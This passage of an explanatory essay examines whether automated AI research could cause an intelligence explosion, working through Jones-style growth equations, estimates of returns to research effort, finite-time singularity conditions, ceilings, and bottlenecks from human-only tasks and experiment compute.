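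That is a big assumption, because more thinking doesn't build a chip factory any faster. Thorstad separately argues, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper, that no algorithm can run faster than its slowest component, so a single bottleneck could stop an explosion. As in Licklider's log, making most of the work almost instant doesn't help much if the rest takes as long as before.

A bottleneck is only permanent if nobody can widen it or avoid it. AI researchers would presumably work on whatever was slowing them down, for instance by designing smaller experiments that answer the same question, but whether they succeeded would depend on the bottleneck. Thorstad's two arguments are a stronger objection together than separately, because AI may produce much more research effort and still be unable to turn it into improvements.

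He is also arguing against a very strong claim. Compressing a few years of progress into months would take far less growth than he has in mind, and could still leave people too little time to check new systems. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion about recent criticism by philosophers, finding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

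### Would a weaker acceleration come first?

People who expect a strong acceleration disagree about whether they would see it coming. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that it would probably be visible well in advance. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build a mediocre one, and companies will use it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

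People call this a "slow takeoff", which is misleading. At recent growth rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, so doubling in four would be unprecedented. Bostrom used the same phrase for a transition that lasts decades or centuries.

Yudkowsky thinks that the weaker stage could be brief or have little effect on the economy. He points to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours and are about a third of the size, but who have no science or industry. If intelligence has thresholds like this, a modest improvement to an AI could suddenly enable it to do research that earlier versions could not do at all. Similarly, there was little outward sign in Fermi's pile that one more pull on the rod would have a different effect from the previous ones.

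Christiano answers that evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to build technology, so it could leave large gains unused for a long time, until a small change released them. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they have a reason to collect every gain as soon as it becomes available.

As Christiano expected, AI systems are already useful even though they can't yet replace researchers. They write much of the code at AI companies, and anyone can pay to use similar ones. But the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years, and the usefulness of weak systems doesn't rule out a threshold later.

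The two men did make competing forecasts about a smaller question: whether, by the end of 2025, AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky a little, but both had thought it unlikely, and a contest result can't show how the economy will grow.

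If Christiano is right, researchers can measure how strong the feedback is while it is still weak, and governments have time to respond. But measurements of today's systems may be little help in predicting the next ones if Yudkowsky is right.

### What has to be measured

Argument alone can establish that an intelligence explosion is coherent, and that the ability to design a better machine isn't enough to cause one. It can also show that harder problems aren't enough to prevent one. It can't tell us which kind of case AI research is, because that depends on several quantities:

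- how much more research AI can do after each improvement
- how much more research the next improvement takes
- how long each turn of the loop lasts, including experiments and training
- how much of the work AI can't do or speed up

To compare the first two, researchers need to agree on what counts as an improvement. Algorithmic efficiency is a convenient measure because a doubling always means the same thing, whereas a doubling of "intelligence" may not. Economists have therefore built most of their recent equations for the feedback loop around efficiency.

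## How is the feedback loop written as an equation?

Most of these equations adapt economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Jones wanted to explain why growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers kept rising. In his model, *A* was the productivity of a whole economy. People who study AI keep his equation but use *A* for algorithmic efficiency.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) writes growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise efficiency by 10% a year and their productivity then halves, a company needs 2,000 researchers to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Jones's equation adds two reasons why productivity changes.

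### Jones's model

In the equation, *L* is the amount of research labour, δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are, and ^ means "to the power of".

> growth of *A* per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. When λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

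The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which is the growth of *A* divided by *A* itself:

> growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

When β is 0, a team that raises efficiency by 10% this year can do the same every year. The economist Paul Romer assumed this in an influential 1990 model. When β is 1, the rate at which the same team raises efficiency halves each time *A* doubles.

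When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. To keep the growth rate steady, *L*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β. How much extra labour this takes depends on λ/β, which is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the long run, *A* doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort. When *r* is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research effort to double efficiency. When *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency.

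### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency:

> *L* = compute × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation brings in another *A*^λ, and the powers of *A* combine:

> growth of *A* per year = δ × compute^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

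The new power, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent *p*. If compute stays fixed, efficiency grows exponentially when *p* is exactly 1. Each doubling takes longer than the last when *p* is below 1, and less time when *p* is above 1. In the equation, *A* becomes infinite within a finite time for any *p* above 1. This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when *r* is above 1.

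Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, two early AI researchers, had made the same substitution long before, to model AI that speeds up progress in computer hardware. He writes *r* for the exponent called *p* here, which can be confused with the *r* used here. Both have a threshold of 1, so a reader who mixes them up will still be right about whether progress accelerates, but wrong about how much. For example, if λ is 1, a *p* of 1.5 corresponds to an *r* of 2.

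Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the threshold as an amount of research. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, progress speeds up when each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down when it takes more than twice as much.

The table shows the results of the same reasoning for three values of *r*, assuming λ is 1, compute is fixed and the first doubling takes six months.

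| *r* | β | *p* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 |

Progress could still be fast for a while with an *r* of 0.7. AI researchers would probably far outnumber the people they replaced, so progress would speed up sharply at the start. Eth and Davidson suggest that the time for software to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the first five would take about ten months, making software roughly thirty times as efficient. They think this may be similar to what the most powerful AI systems now gain each year from better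 software, better chips and higher spending combined.

The ratio of λ to β, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the last.

All of this depends on research labour growing in proportion to *A*. That is reasonable if *A* measures how little compute a company needs to run its models, but researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute it takes to train them. A company that trains more efficiently can get a more capable model from the same chips, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable".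 The assumption could also understate the value of greater capability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that helped more.

### A condition for any number of loops

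Cunningham and colleagues build a more general condition from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If AI that is 1% more capable makes 0.5% more algorithmic improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.5.

Their method has three steps:

1. Trace every route by which a higher *A* affects how much *A* grows in a year.
2. Multiply the elasticities along each route.
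3. Add up the results.

Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Their basic model of AI progress has two loops. In one, earlier discoveries directly make later ones easier or harder to find. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

Suppose the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.2. In the core loop, a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability brings 1.2% more improvements. The core loop's elasticity is then 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. The two elasticities add up to 0.8, so progress fades. If AI became more useful for research and the 1.2 rose to 1.8, the core loop's elasticity would be 0.9. The sum would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

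The equation with *p* is a special case in which the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the core loop contributes λ, for a total of 1 + λ − β.

The elasticities in a loop multiply, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. If better AI produces few extra improvements because experiments have to wait for compute, the core loop contributes little, however quickly AI itself improves. The elasticities can also change over time. At the laboratory called Spurting, the sum was above 1 until the rest of the training process held progress back.

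The core loop also needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could plausibly improve quickly at these "narrow" capabilities and more slowly at most other work. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy.

If better AI also pays for more chips and data, several quantities grow at once and affect one another, so simple addition no longer works. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a result by the researcher Tom Davidson and three economists, who put all the elasticities in a grid and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for which the threshold is still 1.

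*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) restates the condition as a reproduction number, much like *k* in Fermi's reactor. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the model with fixed compute this is λ/β, so the reproduction number is *r*. Only the part of the boost that survives the whole development process counts, so if half of it is lost in testing, review and training, the reproduction number halves.

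In Burtsev's basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more people makes faster progress without changing its reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence that the number is above 1. The number can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration, because the effect is small at first and each improvement takes time to lead to better research.

He also shows that an industry's reproduction number can be above 1 when no single company's is. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements, perhaps by reading its papers or hiring its staff. Each would then have a total of 1.1, so the two would accelerate together although neither would alone. Measurements inside a single company could miss this effect.

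### How large is *r*?

The quickest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this with US figures that Bloom and colleagues collected. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, so *r* was about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate, which assumes that λ is 1, is about 0.32. With those values, if AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers grew only in proportion to *A*, each doubling of *A* would take more than four times as long as the last.

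The value of *r* for chips is very different, at about 5. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled slightly more than four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives *r*.

Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what such data show. But falling research productivity only means that β is above zero, not that *r* is below 1.

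The values for the economy and for chips differ so much partly because a doubling means something different in each case. Doubling the productivity of the whole American economy is a much bigger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. For the AI feedback loop, a useful estimate of *r* needs a measure of *A* that doubles when the amount of research AI can do doubles.

Software is a closer comparison. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from Epoch AI, whose researchers fitted Jones's equation to data on efficiency and the number of people in each field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models.

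| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.27 to 0.32 | Erdil and colleagues; Bloom and colleagues |
| Transistors on a chip | About 5 | Calculated from the growth figures above |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming, a way of finding the best plan within limits | 1.1 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
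| Image recognition | 1.4 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |

Most of the software estimates of *r* are above 1, but they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for their three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last of these ranges is entirely above 1.

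Cunningham and colleagues use an *r* of about 1 when they calculate how strong the loop is today. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including compute for experiments, both triple each year. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list vary widely, including 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, these would give *r* values of 0.8 and 2.1, so the choice of estimate can determine whether progress appears to accelerate.

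### Why is *r* so hard to measure?

It is often unclear whose work to count. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues could have counted only people working on the leading programs, or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nobody, and faster growth in effort makes *r* look lower. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they did not know how to add up the research behind the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had all contributed to it.

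Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This misses useful work in neighbouring fields, and it counts a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one equally. Companies also keep much of their research secret.

Erdil and colleagues often could not find any measure of research effort that explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. More effort surely does help, but the available data may be too poor to show how much.

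The estimates for AI also come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better ideas may have needed more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues warn that *r* would be lower than the historical data suggest if compute stopped growing or grew slowly. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that AI can use, which would make those estimates too low.

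Even good data may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. When *A* and research effort both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio of the two exponents. In the American data, productivity and the number of researchers rise together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating the exponents. Researchers may therefore be able to tell whether progress would accelerate long before they can estimate how quickly.

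### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues nevertheless use Ho and Whitfill's numbers to estimate what would happen after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value.

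The calculation assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. At that point, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research.
- The effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to *A*.
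- λ and β stay the same throughout.
- Shortages of compute or data don't slow progress, and neither do long training runs.

The estimate assumes that λ and β stay the same through nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold improvement in efficiency without any new chips. But it is cautious in starting from today's pace, which leaves out the jump in speed that full automation would probably bring. If the first doubling took one month instead, all nine would take about four months.

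The value of λ, 1.40, is harder to defend. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would help each other more than they got in each other's way. Ord makes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1. The value may be high only because the data don't separate λ from β well.

The value of λ makes a large difference to the result. If *r* stays at 1.39, the pace takes about 23 months to increase tenfold when λ is 1, and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. If *r* is below 1, and most of the intervals include such values, this loop alone never produces a tenfold increase.

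Nobody has tested the equation under the conditions that matter most, those that would follow full automation of AI research. Economists have mainly checked it against growth of a few percent a year, with research workforces that took decades to multiply. Soon after full automation, millions of AIs could be doing research, but they would still have to solve some problems one after another.

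## Can growth from a feedback loop become infinite by a certain date?

In theory, growth can become infinite by a certain date if the growth exponent *p* in the last section's equation is above 1. Ray Solomonoff derived this kind of result four decades ago, and the simplest version of his model needs no algebra.

Suppose AI does all the research on faster computers and runs on those computers. The first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computers would be infinitely fast by then.

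That version is Ord's simplification. The original, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also included money. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every four years, and that progress would speed up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial scientists, who make computers cheaper, so the next year's budget buys more artificial scientists. In his equations, their number eventually becomes infinite, and a smaller budget only delays this. It takes about 5 years if the first year's budget can buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 22 with a hundredth.

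Solomonoff didn't expect this to happen. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

His model leaves out the rising difficulty of chip research, physical limits and the time it takes to manufacture each generation of chips. In the simple version, thinking takes up all of the first two years. If manufacturing took six months of every doubling and AI couldn't speed it up, the doublings would take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, getting closer to six months each time. Computers would be about eight times as fast after four years, and they would never become infinitely fast.

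### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth that is faster than exponential doesn't have to become infinite by any date. The two go together in most equations for the feedback loop only because economists usually raise *A* to a power. Ord shows this by replacing the power with a logarithm, where *k* is a constant:

> growth of *A* per year = *k* × *A* × log *A*

The percentage growth rate is now *k* × log *A*, which rises with *A*, so growth is faster than exponential. To find out whether *A* becomes infinite by some date, Ord adds up the time that every small gain takes. The total is finite with a power above 1, because the later gains take so little time, but it has no limit with *A* log *A*, so *A* is finite on every date.

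The table compares three hypothetical kinds of growth that all start at 10.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential (*A* log *A*) | Infinite in year 4 (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 million | 40 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 10 quadrillion | Infinite |

The last column is far behind the others for most of the time. Four days before the end of year 4, it has only reached about 4,000. So how fast something is growing doesn't show whether it will become infinite.

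Rising growth rates aren't a reliable sign either. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month and 20% the next, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite. Whether a measure becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of its growth, which nobody can observe in advance. Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

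Growth could take the *A* log *A* form if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from everyone else's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But it lies in a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite, and Ord concedes that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of that zone. This equation alone is therefore a weak argument against growth becoming infinite.

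### Why the length of each turn matters most

The stronger reason is that real feedback loops run in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, because it takes that long to travel between them. These steps are short enough to treat the growth as continuous. In AI research, a step can last months or years, because an improved model can't help with research until someone has trained it.

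If every turn takes the same time, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so *A* can't be infinite on that date, however large the gains are. The doubling times of the laboratory called Exploding added up to 24 months. If each generation took three months, the laboratory would complete only eight in that time. To reach infinity by then, it would have to fit infinitely many doublings into a single generation.

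Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for Jones's equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They assume that an improvement adds to research labour only after a fixed delay, because a company has to deploy it first. Efficiency then stays finite on every date, whatever the value of *r*. Without the delay, and with the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

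A three-month delay prevents growth from becoming infinite by a certain date, but growth is still fast. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold one in 6.4 months and a trillionfold one 6.4 months later. The proof also doesn't cover systems in which some improvements help with research immediately, and a cheaper way of running models would help almost immediately.

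Infinity becomes possible again if the turns keep getting shorter. Ord proves that it then requires two things:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps. Generation times have to shrink towards zero, and do so quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Hans Moravec had noticed this in his own model of computer hardware. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, growth never becomes infinite by a certain date. It does if the tenth is a hundred times as fast as the first, the hundredth ten thousand times as fast, and so on.

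Ord uses two imaginary loops to show that meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. In both loops, the first turn takes a year.

In one loop, the first turn takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on. Each turn multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If *A* starts at 1, it becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth turn produces a number with 620 digits. Yet *A* never becomes infinite, because the turns don't get shorter quickly enough. A thousand turns take about 7.5 years, a million about 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

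In the other loop, the turns shorten very slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years. The *n*th turn adds only 1/*n* to *A*, so the gains keep shrinking. After a million turns and about 13.5 years, *A* has risen by just 14.4. But the infinite series of turns takes only about 101 years in total, and the gains add up without limit, so *A* becomes infinite by then.

### How short can a real loop become?

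In the fastest loop, an agent takes seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. An improvement to pretraining takes months to produce a new model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades to develop.

A company can't avoid the slow loops by relying on the fastest one. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold may find some improvements, but its model stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out soon. The slower loops change more of what makes AI good at research, but they have more steps that need a minimum amount of time.

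AI could shorten some of these steps. Eth and Davidson considered systems that speed up the training of their successors, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. They didn't suggest this could go on forever, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

Even a very short minimum time per generation makes an enormous difference to the result. Suppose that each generation of a company's AI is 10% more capable than the last. The first generation takes 13 weeks, and automation makes each later one take 10% less time than the one before. If this never stopped, infinitely many generations would fit into 130 weeks, and the AI would become infinitely capable. But if no generation can take less than two weeks, the company reaches that minimum after 18 generations, or a little over two years. In week 130, its AI is about 13 times as capable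 as it was at the start.

Progress is still very fast at that point. The company completes 26 generations a year instead of four, so capability rises about 12-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold before. Ord expects an explosion to go through phases like these, and the table adds the hypothetical company's numbers.

| Phase | Generation time | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0. People do the research | 13 weeks | Exponential, about 1.5-fold a year |
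| 1. AI does more and more of it | Falling | Faster than exponential |
| 2. AI does all of it, and generations can't get any shorter | 2 weeks | Exponential, about 12-fold a year |
| 3. Capability nears a ceiling | 2 weeks | Slows down and levels off |

Phase 2 depends on every generation bringing the same percentage gain, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't derive from data. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If *r* were below 1, progress would slow long before it neared a ceiling.

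### Where is the ceiling?

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches perfect intelligence, which people often imagine is the only limit. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be far worse than the best algorithm for the same chip. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. The first system to improve itself might also have limitations that its successors inherit, so two explosions that start from different systems could end at different levels.

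Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, and it couldn't reliably make long-range predictions about chaotic systems such as the weather. It would also have only one star's worth of energy and matter for a long time, because other stars are far away.

An equation that leads to infinity can describe growth well until a limit takes over. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate had risen for centuries but began to fall within about a decade of their paper. The approaching infinity was a sign that something would have to change, but the curve couldn't show what or when.

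### Infinite on which scale?

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose a system does hour-long tasks. If it fails at one task in ten, it works for ten hours between failures on average, and if it fails at one in a thousand, it works for a thousand hours. If it stops failing altogether, the time between failures is infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%.

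METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do tasks like those in METR's test at any length without failing. The model might still be bad at learning on the job or at having original ideas, and another model might do much harder tasks with less compute. METR also couldn't observe an infinite time horizon with its current tasks, because the longest take people about 16 hours, as Ord notes.

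Infinite algorithmic efficiency would be similarly limited. It would amount to unlimited compute for training and running models, but the models might still do poorly at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

Other changes of scale matter less. Taking a logarithm can't create or remove an infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. But it can affect whether AI progress counts as "faster than exponential". Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so a chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is improving linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other.

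### How much progress could fit into a year?

For most practical purposes, it matters less whether growth could become infinite than how far and how fast AI would improve before it reached a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated this for software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. They start once AI can replace each human researcher with 30 much faster systems, one of the meanings of ASARA. They then simulate what follows many times, with different values for three uncertain quantities:

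- how much faster software progress becomes at the start
- the returns to research effort, *r*
- how much software can improve before it reaches a ceiling

They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means what a year brings at the recent pace, including the gains from more and better chips.

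The ceiling is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain, and asked others to review the results. In a later discussion of the paper, he called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed. He agreed that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could presumably also make small explosions more likely, if it included some of the lower ceilings on Ord's list.

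The time each generation takes also limits the pace of progress. If a generation takes three months, only four fit into a year. To fit three years of progress at today's pace into one year, each generation would have to bring nine months' worth. To fit in ten years of progress, each would have to bring two and a half years' worth. With one-month generations, each would have to bring three months' worth in the first case and ten months' worth in the second. Long training runs make the larger estimate harder to reach but don't rule it out, because companies can also improve a model between runs.

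Neither estimate requires progress to keep accelerating. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

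## What could hold the loop back, and what could feed it?

By the same arithmetic as in Licklider's log, AI research would be at most ten times as fast if AI did 90% of it instantly, and only 1.6 times as fast if AI made half of it four times as fast. The slow part might be work that AI can't do, an experiment that has to wait for chips, or a training run that takes three months. More chips and money could ease some of these limits, and better AI could help to get both.

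### Tasks that AI can't do

Economists call this problem the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up most of the cost and limit overall progress. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. In their model, rapid progress on some tasks can't keep growth accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind, so they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

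In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adapts their model to AI research and finds that partial automation could be enough. Much depends on whether a company can make up for scarce work with plentiful work, for example by running a hundred automated tests instead of asking a senior researcher which one to run. The table shows the maximum research speedup if AI did its share of the tasks instantly and all the human researchers moved to the rest.

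| Share of tasks AI can do | If research needs every task in fixed proportions | With Tadepalli's central value for substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

The central value comes from a model of the whole economy rather than from data on AI companies. It is hard to believe research could go 370 times as fast while people still did a tenth of the tasks. Tadepalli's range of values does include fixed proportions.

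In his model, AI never does all the tasks, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough and AI can do more and more research on each chip. Both conditions are necessary. If AI learned new tasks but needed just as much computing power to run, the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks. The work left to people would hold back progress if AI became more efficient but learned no new tasks.

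Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of work done by people is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and he takes the spread of task lengths from METR's test. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

He expresses both conditions as returns with a threshold of 1, like *r*. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both estimates are very uncertain. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

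The estimate for tasks may well be too high, because a task's length isn't the only thing that makes research hard for AI. A person might need only an hour to decide which experiment is worth running, but a model that can write a week's worth of code might still make that decision badly.

Even where AI can do the work, adding AI researchers might help less and less. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that they speed up progress only if a project can be split into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine. With a constant λ, Jones's equation implies that going from a million researchers to two million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from ten to twenty. The article calls this implausible, but still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

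### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Josh You estimates that such experiments already take up most of OpenAI's R&D compute. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might get by with fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one, which would make labour and compute substitutes. But if only a large experiment can show whether an idea works, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute.

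Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation that covers both cases:

> research effort = (γ × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per employee.

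The table shows how much research effort grows if AI multiplies the labour and compute stays fixed, with γ at 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |

When σ is above 1, acceleration requires *r* to be above 1, the same condition as without experiments. When σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, *r* has to be above 2. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, enough that even a fixed number of people would make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

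One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, which suggests that labour replaces compute easily. It is based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

However, an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2016 would be tiny today. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they help the experiment and the frontier run equally. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

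The two results differ because compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A company that spends a larger share on something as its price falls is probably using it in place of something else, while a company that spends a larger share as the price rises probably can't do without it.

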